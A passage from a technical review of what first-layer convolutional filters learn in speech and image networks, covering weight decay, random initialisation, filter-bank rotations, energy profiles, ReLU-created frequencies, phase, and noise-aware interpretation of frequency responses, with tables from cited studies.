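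where H₀ is the response that training would reach without decay and p is the variance of the training images at that frequency. If p is nine times d, the filter keeps 90% of H₀. If p is a ninth of d, it keeps 10%. Weight decay therefore removes both random and learned responses at frequencies where the data are weak. Since natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, it pushes the network towards those. In deeper linear networks, the equivalent penalty suppresses weak frequencies more aggressively.

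The formula gives the state that training eventually reaches, and the exponential gives the time needed to reach it. A network trained briefly with weak decay may still be far from that state.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary ReLU networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes. They measured how much the network's output changed when they added a little of each wave to the image. As they increased the weight decay, this sensitivity followed the frequency content of the training images more closely. The prediction could fail in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

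Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, may also remove some starting weights without any weight decay. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) attributes a network's ability to find out which inputs matter to this method. The paper also proves that with weight decay, first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs shrink to zero exponentially, both in linear networks and, for batches of one example, in ReLU networks. But irrelevant inputs are still present in the data. At a frequency that never occurs in the data, the gradient is zero in every batch, so the randomness of the batches can't change the weights there. With plain gradient descent, only weight decay or a similar penalty can change them.

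### Does the starting point affect accuracy?

Haider and colleagues introduced their theory with error rates from TIMIT that seem to show how badly random filters do. They report that a network on raw speech got 29.2% of speech sounds wrong when its filters started at random, 18.3% when they were fixed on the mel scale, and 17.8% when the mel-scale filters were fine-tuned. The original study, *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition*, gives 17.3% for the fine-tuned filters and 17.8% for the network with ordinary mel features.

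| First layers | Error on development set | Error on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mel features | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| Mel-like filters, fixed | 18.3% | 21.8% |
| Mel-like start, filters trained | 17.3% | 20.3% |
| Mel-like start, filters and averaging trained | 17.4% | 20.6% |
| Random start, filters and averaging trained | 29.2% | 31.7% |

The gap of about 12 points doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because the random start also affected the next step, where the network squares the filter outputs and averages them over 25 milliseconds. The mel-like versions started with a smooth window for this averaging, while the random version had to learn its window too. Training hardly changed the smooth window when it was trainable.

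*End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform*, by the same group, tested the two steps separately on recordings of read newspaper text. With the averaging fixed as a smooth window, the word error rate was 5.7% for randomly initialised filters and 6.1% for filters initialised as Gabor filters. When the averaging started as a smooth window but could change, the rates were 5.8% and 6.3%. The group concluded that a suitable averaging window removes the need for careful initialisation of the filters. The new networks also had an extra normalisation step and were trained on a different dataset, so the window may not explain the whole improvement. But the result makes it unlikely that random filters alone caused the large gap on TIMIT.

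A similar error rate also doesn't show that the filters have a similar shape. The random filters may have become clean band-pass filters, or they may have stayed noisy while later layers compensated. The study reports error rates for the randomly initialised filters but not their frequency responses. The same caution applies to the speech recogniser trained on 960 hours, where random and gammatone initialisation gave equal word error rates.

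The effect of initialisation also depends on whether the network trains with labels. *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) compared mel-scale and random initialisation for LEAF and SincNet on AudioSet. Random initialisation did slightly worse when the networks trained on labelled sounds. It did better when they trained without labels, a result the paper calls counterintuitive.

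### Filters that hardly move

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte measured how far training moves a filter bank in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*. They started LEAF's 40 Gabor filters with centre frequencies spaced on the mel scale, spaced on the bark scale (another scale based on hearing), spaced evenly, or chosen at random. They trained one network to detect speech in noisy recordings and another to identify 397 bird species.

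They treated each filter's response as a probability distribution and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between its starting version P and its trained version Q:

D(P, Q) = √(½ [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)]), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same asymmetric measure that Palaz and colleagues used to compare spectra. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical filters to 1 for filters that don't overlap. For a Gabor filter that shifts slightly without changing its width, the distance is about equal to the shift divided by the width of the response at half its height. A distance of 0.07 therefore corresponds to a shift of about 7% of the bandwidth.

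| Starting positions | Distance, speech detection | Score, speech detection | Distance, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.858 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Bark scale | 0.10 | 0.846 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Mel scale | 0.13 | 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.759 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

The score for speech detection is the area under the curve of true against false detections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The random bank moved the most in both tasks, but it remained clearly worse than the others in speech detection. In the bird task it drifted towards even spacing. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte argue that if training worked as intended, all four banks would perform about equally well by the end. They suspect that training gets stuck in local optima.

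The mel-scale bank also shows that a small distance from the starting positions doesn't prove those positions were good. A trained bank may resemble the mel scale only because it started there. If the mel-scale positions had been good for speech detection, the evenly spaced bank should have moved towards them, but it moved the least of all the banks and scored higher than the mel-scale bank.

The study shows that LEAF's filters keep their starting positions, but not that random taps persist, because LEAF's filters can't become noisy. A free filter has hundreds of weights instead of LEAF's two, so training can change its response at one frequency without moving the whole band. In image networks, the sensitivity of the whole first-layer bank moves far from its starting profile.

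### Looking for the leftover noise itself

The most direct evidence comes from networks trained to learn filters of known shape. In *Fitting Auditory Filterbanks with Multiresolution Neural Networks*, Lostanlen, Haider and colleagues (2023) trained a layer of free filters to reproduce the output energies of standard auditory filter banks. The taps started as Gaussian noise. For speech, they used a gammatone bank as the target and trained on recordings of vowels.

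The free filters learned the right frequencies but kept "noisy artifacts", especially in the outer parts of the kernel, where the target filter is close to zero. Since the target was smooth, the task can't have required this noise. Vanishing gradients can't explain it either, because there was only one layer. The noise had little effect on how well the filters matched the target. The average error was 2.12 for free filters and 10.14 for Gabor filters, which can't reproduce the asymmetric shape of a gammatone.

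Leftover starting values would explain the pattern well. Recordings of vowels have little power at many frequencies, so training would do little to clean up the response there. But Lostanlen and colleagues didn't compare the noise in the filters with the starting weights, and incomplete training could also have added noise. They also didn't report training the same filters on white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. If the artifacts disappeared with white noise, weak frequencies in the data would be the likely cause.

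Filters that start out random don't always end up noisy. The group's own design, MuReNN, splits the sound into octaves with fixed wavelet filters and then learns short filters within each octave. The learned filters also started from Gaussian noise but came out smoother, and MuReNN's error on speech was slightly lower, at 2.00. The short filters have no long outer parts where noise could remain, and the fixed wavelets limit the frequencies each filter can pass.

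*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) found clear traces of the initial random weights in trained image networks. Its networks have fixed wavelet filters and learn only how to mix channels. In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the learned part of the weights occupied about 30 directions, compared with a layer width of 128. The remaining directions had the same statistics as the random initialisation, and removing them didn't reduce accuracy. In a seven-layer version, training mainly stretched the initial weights along the learned directions, and undoing the stretch recovered weights close to their initial values.

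These weights mix channels and have no frequency response of their own, so the result shows only that ordinary training can leave random values in place. The paper also examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, whose kernels do extend across space, and found almost no random part in them. This suggests that a standard classifier trained on plenty of data keeps little of its random initialisation, at least in the layers studied, which didn't include the first.

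Godfrey and colleagues looked for leftovers from random initialisation in whole networks and argued against them. They trained networks on images with the lowest frequencies removed and found that the networks were still sensitive to those frequencies. To test whether this sensitivity came from the starting weights, they measured the same networks before training. In many cases, sensitivity to low frequencies had increased during training. Sensitivity that was merely left over could not have increased, so they considered activation functions, small kernels and pooling more likely causes.

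The comparison doesn't fully rule out leftover irregularity in the first layer. A network's sensitivity depends on all its layers, and training can increase the gain of the later ones. If the first-layer response at a missing frequency stays at its initial value while the gain of the later layers grows tenfold, the network's sensitivity at that frequency can still rise.

A cleaner test would compare each trained filter with its own starting weights, frequency by frequency and including phase. Leftover noise, unlike noise that arose during training, would match the starting weights in the size and phase of its peaks, apart from uniform shrinking by weight decay. Training can also create irregularity, since the free filters in the LEAF experiments started smooth and became spiky. None of the studies of free audio filters described here reports this comparison, although it needs only one extra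 copy of the weights.

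## Why can a filter bank be regular when its single filters are not?

The two-tap filters [1, 1]/√2 and [1, −1]/√2 have squared responses of 1 + cos ω and 1 − cos ω, so the first is low-pass and the second is high-pass. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are [1, 0] and [0, 1], which pass every frequency at full strength. Researchers call this kind of mixture a rotation, here by 45 degrees, because it preserves lengths and angles, and many use the word even when the mixture includes a reflection. Neither new filter selects a band, but the squared responses of each pair sum to 2 at every frequency.

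If the next layer is linear, it can undo the rotation by taking the sum and difference of the two outputs and dividing each by √2, which recovers the low-pass and high-pass signals. The single filters therefore don't need to be regular, as long as the bank as a whole covers the right frequencies.

The same holds for larger banks. A random rotation of 64 clean band-pass filters turns each one into a random mixture of all 64 bands, which looks about as noisy as an untrained filter, but the summed squared response stays the same. Training shouldn't favour the clean version, because both versions can produce the same outputs and weight decay penalises them equally. Rotating a set of weights doesn't change the sum of their squares.

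By contrast, the cumulative frequency response changes under rotation because it adds up magnitudes instead of squared magnitudes. Without normalisation, it ranges from 1.41 to 2 for the first pair and is 2 everywhere for the second.

### What an activation function changes

Most networks have an activation function between the two layers, so the next layer can't undo every rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which mixtures of channels can move from one side of an activation function to the other without changing the result. With no activation function, any invertible mixture can. With ReLU, a mixture can move across only if it does nothing more than reorder the channels and multiply each one by a positive number. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes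 the scaling case, in which multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Neither reordering nor scaling changes the shape of any filter's frequency response.

Rotating the two-tap filters by 45 degrees can lose information once ReLU is applied. Suppose two neighbouring samples are −1 and −2. The rotated filters, [1, 0] and [0, 1], give −1 and −2, and ReLU turns both into zero. The samples −2 and −1 also become two zeros, so no later layer can tell the two cases apart at that position. The original high-pass filter does separate them, because its output after ReLU is 0.71 in the first case and zero in the second.

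A wide layer restores much of the lost freedom. If it contains both a filter and its negative, the next layer can subtract one ReLU output from the other and recover the full linear output, since max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* found a similar effect in trained networks without building in such pairs. After suitable rotations, the activations of networks trained from different random starts became more alike as the layers got wider. This held for most layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but in the last few the remaining mismatch was about as large as the activations themselves.

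The paper also tested new weights drawn at random with the same covariances as the trained ones. For wide networks on CIFAR-10, these gave similar accuracy, so the individual weights didn't matter much as long as their covariances were preserved. However, these weights only mixed channels. According to Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, the units of a layer together filter certain directions of the input, while each single unit only sets an axis for the next layer.

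### Building good filters out of random ones

The most direct test of recombination is to leave the spatial filters random and train everything else. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, did this with several image classifiers. Their argument starts from a simple identity. If a 1×1 layer with weights a_ij directly follows a layer of spatial filters W_j, the two together apply the filters

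V_i = Σ a_ij W_j, summed over j,

so training the 1×1 layer amounts to training new spatial filters within the span of the old ones.

With frozen random filters, networks that have 1×1 layers after their spatial layers lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with 1×1 layers lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, which has none, lost 35. These networks have normalisation and activation functions between the spatial and 1×1 layers, so the identity holds only approximately.

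To remove that interference, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer with a larger set of spatial filters followed immediately by a 1×1 layer. An expansion of 8 means eight times as many spatial filters as output channels. The table shows single training runs of a modified ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Expansion | Accuracy, random filters | Accuracy, learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| No added 1×1 layer | 37.9% | 72.6% |
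| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

An expansion of 8 nearly closes the gap, perhaps because it is close to 9. A 3×3 filter has nine weights per input channel, so in a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, any filter can be built exactly by combining nine times as many random filters as there are outputs.

In such a network, the frequency responses of the spatial filters are pure noise, yet the network classifies photographs about as well as an ordinary one. An analyst should therefore first combine the two layers into the filters V_i, which the network effectively applies, and then take their Fourier transforms. The layers cannot be combined exactly if there is a ReLU between them.

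Training may not find a filter even when the network can build it. In the first layer, which has three colours and 16 outputs, an expansion of 16 is enough to build any 9×9 filter from random kernels, but the mixtures never became as sharp as learned filters. Learned 9×9 kernels vary mostly near the centre, while mixtures of random kernels vary equally everywhere. The accuracy gap grew with kernel size, though enough expansion closed it.

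### The energy profile

Since single filters can change under rotation without much effect, it makes sense to measure something that doesn't change. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, proposed the energy profile. They cut the training images into patches the size of a first-layer filter and compute the principal components u_i of those patches. The profile of a bank of K filters w_k is the list of values e_i given by

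e_i² = (1/K) Σ (w_k · u_i)², summed over the K filters.

Each e_i measures how strongly the bank responds, on average, to component i. If W is the matrix with one filter per row, e_i² is the squared length of W u_i divided by K. Rotating the filters among themselves rotates W u_i without changing its length. For patches of two neighbouring pixels, the components are [1, 1]/√2 and [1, −1]/√2. Both two-filter banks have e_i² = ½ for each component.

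The principal components are roughly waves, so ranking them by variance approximately orders them by frequency, lowest first. This order is less exact for colour patches. A 3×3 patch in three colours has 27 components, some of which are colour differences. A slow change from red to green can have less variance than a faster change in brightness, so the middle of the ranking isn't purely middle frequencies.

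Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by their correlation coefficient. They trained the classifier VGG11 on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and on CelebA (face photographs).

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
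| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| True and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The trained banks were most sensitive to components in the middle of the ranking and less so to those at either end. Pretrained ImageNet networks had similar profiles.

Part of this smoothness comes from averaging. In an untrained filter, the energy in one component varies from filter to filter with a standard deviation of 141% of its mean. Averaging over 64 filters reduces this to 18%, or about 9% for e_i itself. So a bank can have an almost flat profile even though each of its filters is noise, without a later layer recombining them.

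Averaging also explains the near-zero correlations with the untrained networks. The ups and downs of a nearly flat profile are random, so they won't correlate with anything. The low correlations show that the trained profile has a shape the starting weights lacked, but they don't measure how far the weights moved. The agreement across seeds and labels is much stronger evidence, since chance would not produce the same hump each time.

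In ReLU networks, the profile also depends on the relative scale of the filters, which can change without affecting the network's function. For example, multiplying one filter by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but multiplies that filter's contribution to every e_i² by 100. The profile ignores rotations, even though ReLU networks can't undo them exactly.

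### Does the middle peak help with the task?

An obvious explanation for the peak is that middle frequencies are the most useful for recognising objects. High frequencies contain much of the noise, and very low ones depend on the lighting. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the network on CIFAR-10. Shallow VGG networks did worse than they did with a trained first layer, but the difference shrank with depth until it almost vanished, both in training and on new images. The later layers evidently learned to work with random filters.

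This case favoured random filters because VGG11's first layer, like VGG16's, has enough filters to preserve each patch completely before the activation function. Random filters may work less well when the first-layer kernels are larger. When Gavrikov and Keuper froze all spatial filters, ResNet-50, which has a 7×7 first layer, lost more accuracy than a version with smaller first-layer kernels, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

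Second, Chowers and Weiss trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels, even though no set of frequencies should be especially good for predicting random labels. Guth and Ménard found something similar in later layers when they computed the principal patterns of all kernels in each layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. Training with random labels gave nearly the same patterns. The patterns were also alike across depths, kernel sizes and datasets, except in the first layer, where they were different. This similarity wasn't apparent from single filters.

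The task can affect the profile, despite the results of Chowers and Weiss's two tests. In another experiment, they ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one chosen component and divided the ranking into ten classes. With the 15th of the 27 components, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. So training changes the profile when the labels depend directly on the energy in one component. Labels such as "cat" and "truck" don't depend on any single component in this way.

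### Why the peak moves during training

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network with one convolutional layer and no activation function. It averages the outputs of all filters over the whole image and trains by gradient descent on the squared error. The prediction depends only on the average filter and the average patch p̄. Leaving out constant factors, each training step changes the average filter w by

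w(t) = w(t − 1) − η (A w(t − 1) − b),

where η is the step size, A is the average of p̄p̄ᵀ over the images, and b is the average of p̄ times the label. Along a principal component whose input variance is λ², this is a geometric series with ratio 1 − ηλ². After t steps from zero, it adds up to (b · u)(1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t)/λ².

They then assume that the labels are unrelated to the individual components. Any remaining correlation is due to chance, and its typical size is proportional to λ. Substituting this gives the profile

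e(t) ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t| / λ,

plus whatever the starting weights contribute. The printed formula also divides by η², but that is the same for all components and doesn't affect the shape.

For example, suppose that three components have squared input energies λ² of 10, 1 and 0.01, in order of rising frequency, and that the step size is 0.05. The relative sensitivities are:

| Training steps | λ² = 10 | λ² = 1 | λ² = 0.01 |
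|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.16** | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.32 | **0.40** | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.32 | **0.99** | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 | **3.94** |
| No limit | 0.32 | 1 | **10** |

At first, sensitivity is highest to the strongest component, because that component produces the largest gradient. This sensitivity reaches its final value within a few steps. From step 8 until step 210, sensitivity is highest to the middle component, and after that to the weakest. With unlimited training, the sensitivity to each component is 1/λ.

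That final state is called whitening. The sensitivity to a component with input amplitude λ is 1/λ, so all components are equally strong in the output, as in white noise. After 100 steps, the whitening is only partial. Sensitivity times input amplitude is 1.00 for the first component, 0.99 for the second and 0.05 for the third.

For small step sizes, the peak is always near the component with λ² ≈ 1.26/(ηt), so training ten times as long moves it to components with a tenth of the variance. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so the peak frequency should grow with the square root of training time. A band-pass peak in a bank's average response can reflect the statistics of the images and when training stopped, even if those frequencies are no more useful than others.

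The early part of this sequence also fits the early emphasis on low frequencies in Ravanelli and Bengio's unconstrained network, since most of the power in speech is at low frequencies.

### How well does the theory hold up?

The formula fits real networks well. Its correlation with measured profiles was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 across five ImageNet networks, compared with 0.1 for untrained weights. When Chowers and Weiss amplified one component in all the training patches, the profile changed as the formula predicted.

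However, they chose the number of steps t that gave the best fit for each network. Changing t moves the hump along the ranking, so the fit confirms the hump's shape but not its position. Other single-humped curves might fit equally well. A stricter test would take t from the actual training run, or follow one network's profile through training and check whether its peak moves as predicted.

More seriously, the derivation assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, but Chowers and Weiss report a correlation above 0.5 between pixels ten positions apart, and overlapping patches share pixels. The derivation needs this assumption because without it, averaging a linear filter's output over the whole image leaves only the sum of the filter's weights times the image's average brightness, apart from effects at the borders. Such a network would learn almost nothing about any component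 except the constant ones. An activation function before the averaging avoids this, but then the derivation no longer applies.

Another step in the proof fails even if the patches are uncorrelated. The step is that, with enough data, the absolute value of the chance correlation between the labels and a component settles close to its mean. But the mean shrinks as fast as the spread, so the standard deviation stays at 76% of the mean however large the dataset. The formula therefore describes the average over many sets of labels, and a single linear network would have a jagged profile. For a hump that varies by half of its mean height, the profiles from two independent sets of labels would typically correlate at only about 0.3. Profiles from real networks correlate at 0.90 to 0.96, probably because their filters learn different things and the random factors average out.

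In the linear model, every filter receives exactly the same update, so filters that start from very small weights all become copies of one filter. The theory can therefore explain an average profile but not a bank of varied filters, and it doesn't address why single filters are irregular.

The theory also does not fully explain the experiment with sorted images. The labels in that experiment depend on the energy in a component, which ignores sign, whereas a linear network can use only the signed value. So for most components, the linear model would predict hardly any change in the profile, but the real networks' profiles changed a lot.

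The general mechanism still holds. Gradient descent learns strong input components before weak ones, as in Advani and Saxe's linear layer. Two other analyses support this. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) showed that linear networks learn along the principal components in order, and that ordinary convolutional networks learn training examples in a similar order to linear ones. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, derived from the structure of the data that linear convolutional networks learn in ordered stages.

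### Is whitening useful?

Real first layers whiten their input to some extent. Chowers and Weiss measured how similar the outputs of all 64 filters were at positions ten pixels apart. The correlation was about 0.2 for trained filters and above 0.5 for random filters, which is almost the same as for the raw pixels. Perfect whitening would bring it to zero. Chowers and Weiss kept the claim of approximate whitening in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023.

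Weiss and Antonio Torralba later returned to the question in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by rewarding similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. The paper proves that for simple alterations, a small network's best solution is partial whitening. When the alterations include added noise, the sensitivity again peaks at middle frequencies, but for a different reason. The reward for different outputs favours weak frequencies, while robustness to noise favours strong ones. This peak is part of the optimal solution, so it doesn't depend on when training stops.

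The paper also shows that whitening can help with recognition. Networks with one convolutional layer were trained and then used to classify CIFAR-10 images by comparing the network's outputs for them with its outputs for known images. Contrastive training improved accuracy considerably over random weights, and most of the gain came from partial whitening. For most alterations, an untrained method that kept the 32 strongest principal components and scaled them to roughly equal strength did about as well as the trained network with ReLU. The exception was a set of stronger alterations taken from leading methods, where the network learned more localised filters that did more than whiten.

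This result is compatible with the freezing experiment. A deep classifier's later layers can compensate for random first-layer filters, but a method that compares the filters' outputs directly has no later layers.

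## Does a filter's frequency response show what the network relies on?

A filter's frequency response shows what the whole network relies on only under three assumptions, each of which can fail: the activation function leaves the frequencies unchanged, the filter passes what is useful and blocks what isn't, and later layers use the filter's output.

### Rectification creates new frequencies

ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave. For a cosine of height 1, the result has the Fourier series

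max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

The original wave keeps half its height. The output also contains a constant of 0.32 and a wave of height 0.21 at twice the frequency. About 50% of the output's power is at the original frequency, 41% in the constant and 9% at the doubled frequency.

The first term of the series is constant only if the wave's height is constant. For example, the fine texture (1 + 0.5 cos 0.05πn) cos 0.9πn, whose contrast changes slowly, consists of three waves, at 0.85π, 0.9π and 0.95π, so a high-pass filter passes it and a low-pass filter mostly blocks it. After ReLU, the first term becomes (1 + 0.5 cos 0.05πn)/π, which contains a slow wave that wasn't in the input. A low-pass filter in the next layer can pick up this wave. Together, the two layers measure how strong the fine texture is in each part of the image, although from its plot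 the second filter would appear to follow slow changes in brightness.

The doubled frequency can also alias without any subsampling. Twice 0.9π is 1.8π, which is above the Nyquist frequency and so appears as 0.2π.

Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) worked out in *DC is all you need* which frequencies ReLU creates from a sum of waves. They write ReLU as (x + |x|)/2 and |x| as √(x²). Squaring a sum of waves with frequencies f_i gives a constant, waves at 2f_i, and waves at the sums and differences f_i ± f_j. Expanding the square root as a Taylor series adds further combinations of these frequencies. If the waves have amplitudes a_i, the leading term of the series gives a constant of (√2/4)√(Σa_i²).

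This constant is only approximate, because later terms of the series also contribute to it. For a single cosine of height 1 it is 0.354, which is 11% above the exact value of 1/π. For a sum of many unrelated waves it is about 25% too high. The series also converges only where x² is less than twice its average, and for a sum of four equal waves x² can reach eight times its average. Kechris and colleagues suggest scaling the signal down first, but this reduces x² and its average by the same factor. Their list of new frequencies is still right, because polynomials with only even powers of x can approximate |x| as closely as one likes.

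A network can use the constant to tell frequencies apart without a filter tuned to any of them. If a filter's magnitude response is b at the frequency of a wave of height a, the average output after ReLU is about ab/π. Kechris and colleagues demonstrated this with a single two-tap filter, randomly initialised and never trained, followed by ReLU and an average over time. Waves near 3, 5 and 10 hertz gave three clearly different averages. The filter's response rises or falls steadily, with no band around any of these frequencies, so its plot doesn't reveal this use. The demonstration depends on the waves having the same height, because a weak wave with a strong response could give the same average as a strong wave with a weak response.

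A second experiment is less informative. Kechris and colleagues trained networks without activation functions on the same waves and found that the networks learned more easily when each input included a constant. But they set this constant to 1, 2 or 3 according to the correct class, so the input contained the answer.

They also examined a working network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor. The output of its third convolutional layer contained a strong constant component and several multiples of the heart rate. Average pooling removed the higher multiples, but the constant component was still prominent in the sixth layer. The frequency response of a filter in these later layers therefore partly describes its effect on frequencies that earlier layers created.

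### What a magnitude plot leaves out

The filters [1, −1] and [−1, 1] have the same magnitude response at every frequency. At a step in brightness from 0 to 1, the first outputs +1 and the second outputs −1. ReLU keeps the first output and sets the second to zero. After ReLU, the first filter therefore detects steps from dark to bright, and the second detects steps from bright to dark. Their phases differ by half a cycle, which a magnitude plot doesn't show.

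Any one-dimensional kernel is the sum of a part that is symmetric about its centre and a part that is antisymmetric. With the middle tap at k = 0, the symmetric part determines the cosine sum C in the frequency response C − iS, and the antisymmetric part determines the sine sum S. The magnitude √(C² + S²) combines C and S into one number. A purely symmetric kernel leaves a wave in place or reverses its sign, while a purely antisymmetric one shifts it by a quarter of a cycle.

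Frija-Altarac and Toews studied how the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a kernel move activity across a feature map when ReLU follows each layer. The symmetric kernel [1, 1] spreads a single bright pixel out evenly. The antisymmetric kernel [−1, 1] leaves one bright pixel after ReLU, shifted by half a pixel. Repeating this kernel moves the pixel steadily in one direction, and alternating it with [1, −1] moves the pixel back and forth. For 3×3 kernels that mix a constant with a slope, activity travelled further per layer when the antisymmetric part made up a larger share of the kernel's energy.

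They compare this share to the momentum of a particle in special relativity, which is only an analogy. In *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network*, Shukla and Toews (2026) extend the analogy and model the direction of the shift in each layer of an untrained network as a coin flip. In their model, 16 layers of two-tap difference filters typically move a pixel by about two positions, out of a maximum of eight. The magnitude plots of those filters would be the same whichever way the pixel moved.

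Frija-Altarac and Toews's claim that a symmetric kernel never moves the centre of the activity is too strong. Their proof adds up the responses to individual pixels, which isn't valid after ReLU. For example, the symmetric kernel [−1, 2, −1] turns the neighbouring values 1 and 2 into 0 and 3, and produces negative values on both sides, which ReLU sets to zero. This moves the centre by a third of a pixel. The claim holds if the kernel has no negative weights.

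In his thesis with Toews, Frija-Altarac also measured symmetry in trained VGG16 and ResNet50 networks, using the kernels with the largest weights in each layer. Early layers were mostly antisymmetric and deeper layers mostly symmetric. Frija-Altarac and Toews count a kernel as antisymmetric if its antisymmetric part holds at least 75% of its energy, and as symmetric if that part holds at most 25%. Their formula for random 3×3 kernels implies that about 40% of untrained kernels count as antisymmetric and only 3% as symmetric. The symmetry of the deep layers is therefore much stronger evidence that training had an effect than the antisymmetry of the early ones.

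The imbalance comes from how they define symmetry for images. They call a pattern symmetric only if rotating it by 90 degrees or mirroring it changes nothing, and count everything else as antisymmetric. A saddle, with two positive and two negative corners, counts as antisymmetric even though its sine sum is zero. So in two dimensions, their measure doesn't show how much a kernel shifts the phase of a wave.

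Averages over kernels give even less information about phase. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, found that the average kernel of a layer tends to be symmetric about its centre across many network designs and datasets. But a layer with equal numbers of [1, 0, −1] and [−1, 0, 1] kernels has an average of zero, so the antisymmetric parts of kernels can cancel in the average even when every kernel has one.

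Networks don't seem to need filters that can shift a wave's phase by any amount. In *SymNet*, Dzhezyan and Cecotti (2019) forced kernels to have one of several symmetries during training. A kernel that equals its own reflection through the centre can only leave a wave unshifted or flip its sign, and one that equals the negative of its reflection can only shift the wave by a quarter of a cycle in either direction. The constrained networks had considerably fewer free weights than ordinary ones and classified images about as well.

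Stricter symmetry also restricts the magnitude response. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) tested several levels of symmetry on CIFAR-10. Only the mildest level, left–right mirror symmetry, improved accuracy on new images. The paper attributes the difficulty with higher levels to the loss of orientation selectivity, since a highly symmetric kernel responds the same way to edges in different directions. This loss therefore seems to harm accuracy more than losing the free choice of phase, although the two papers used different networks.

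### A dip in the response can mean noise

A filter may block a useful frequency because that frequency contains too much noise. A dip in the filter's response therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't need that frequency, though people often read it that way.

Suppose that at some frequency the input consists of a signal with power S and unrelated noise with power N. If a filter multiplies this frequency by H, its expected squared error in recovering the signal is

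(1 − H)²S + H²N.

The first part is the signal that the filter loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. The error is smallest when

H = S/(S + N).

This is the Wiener filter, the standard optimal linear filter in signal processing. If the signal has a power of 1 at two frequencies, and the noise has a power of 0.1 at the first and 9 at the second, the best responses are 0.91 and 0.10. A plot would show a strong band and a deep dip, although the signal is equally strong at both frequencies.

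In Ravanelli and Bengio's experiment with added noise, both networks learned to block the noisy band, although speech still has energy there. Someone who saw the filters but didn't know about the noise might conclude that this band carries no information about who is speaking.

Multiplying the filter's response by the power spectrum of its input corrects for the noise. The input has power S + N, so in the ideal case

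H × (S + N) = S,

which is the spectrum of the signal. In the example, 0.91 × 1.1 and 0.10 × 10 both give 1. Haufe and colleagues (2014) made the general argument in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. To get the pattern of a linear filter with a single output, one multiplies its weights by the covariance matrix of the input and divides by the variance of the output. For a long recording whose statistics don't change over time, multiplying by the covariance matrix amounts to multiplying by the power spectrum.

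The same problem occurs across sensors. If one electrode records a brain signal plus interference and a second records only the interference, the best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first. The second electrode then has a weight as large as the first's, though it records no brain signal.

In *Decoding and interpreting cortical signals with a compact convolutional neural network*, Petrosyan and colleagues (2021) applied this correction to a convolutional network that predicts finger movements from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Each branch of the network combines the electrode signals into one, applies a temporal filter, then rectifies and smooths the result. As in the texture example, rectification turns a fast wave, here a brain rhythm, into a slow measure of its strength. To interpret a branch, the researchers multiply the frequency response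 of its temporal filter by the power spectrum of the signal that reaches the filter.

For a filter that isn't optimal, the product of response and power spectrum shows only which input frequencies vary together with the filter's output. A single-tap filter passes all frequencies equally, so the product is just the power spectrum of the data. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so the product looks strongly low-pass even though the filter doesn't favor low frequencies.

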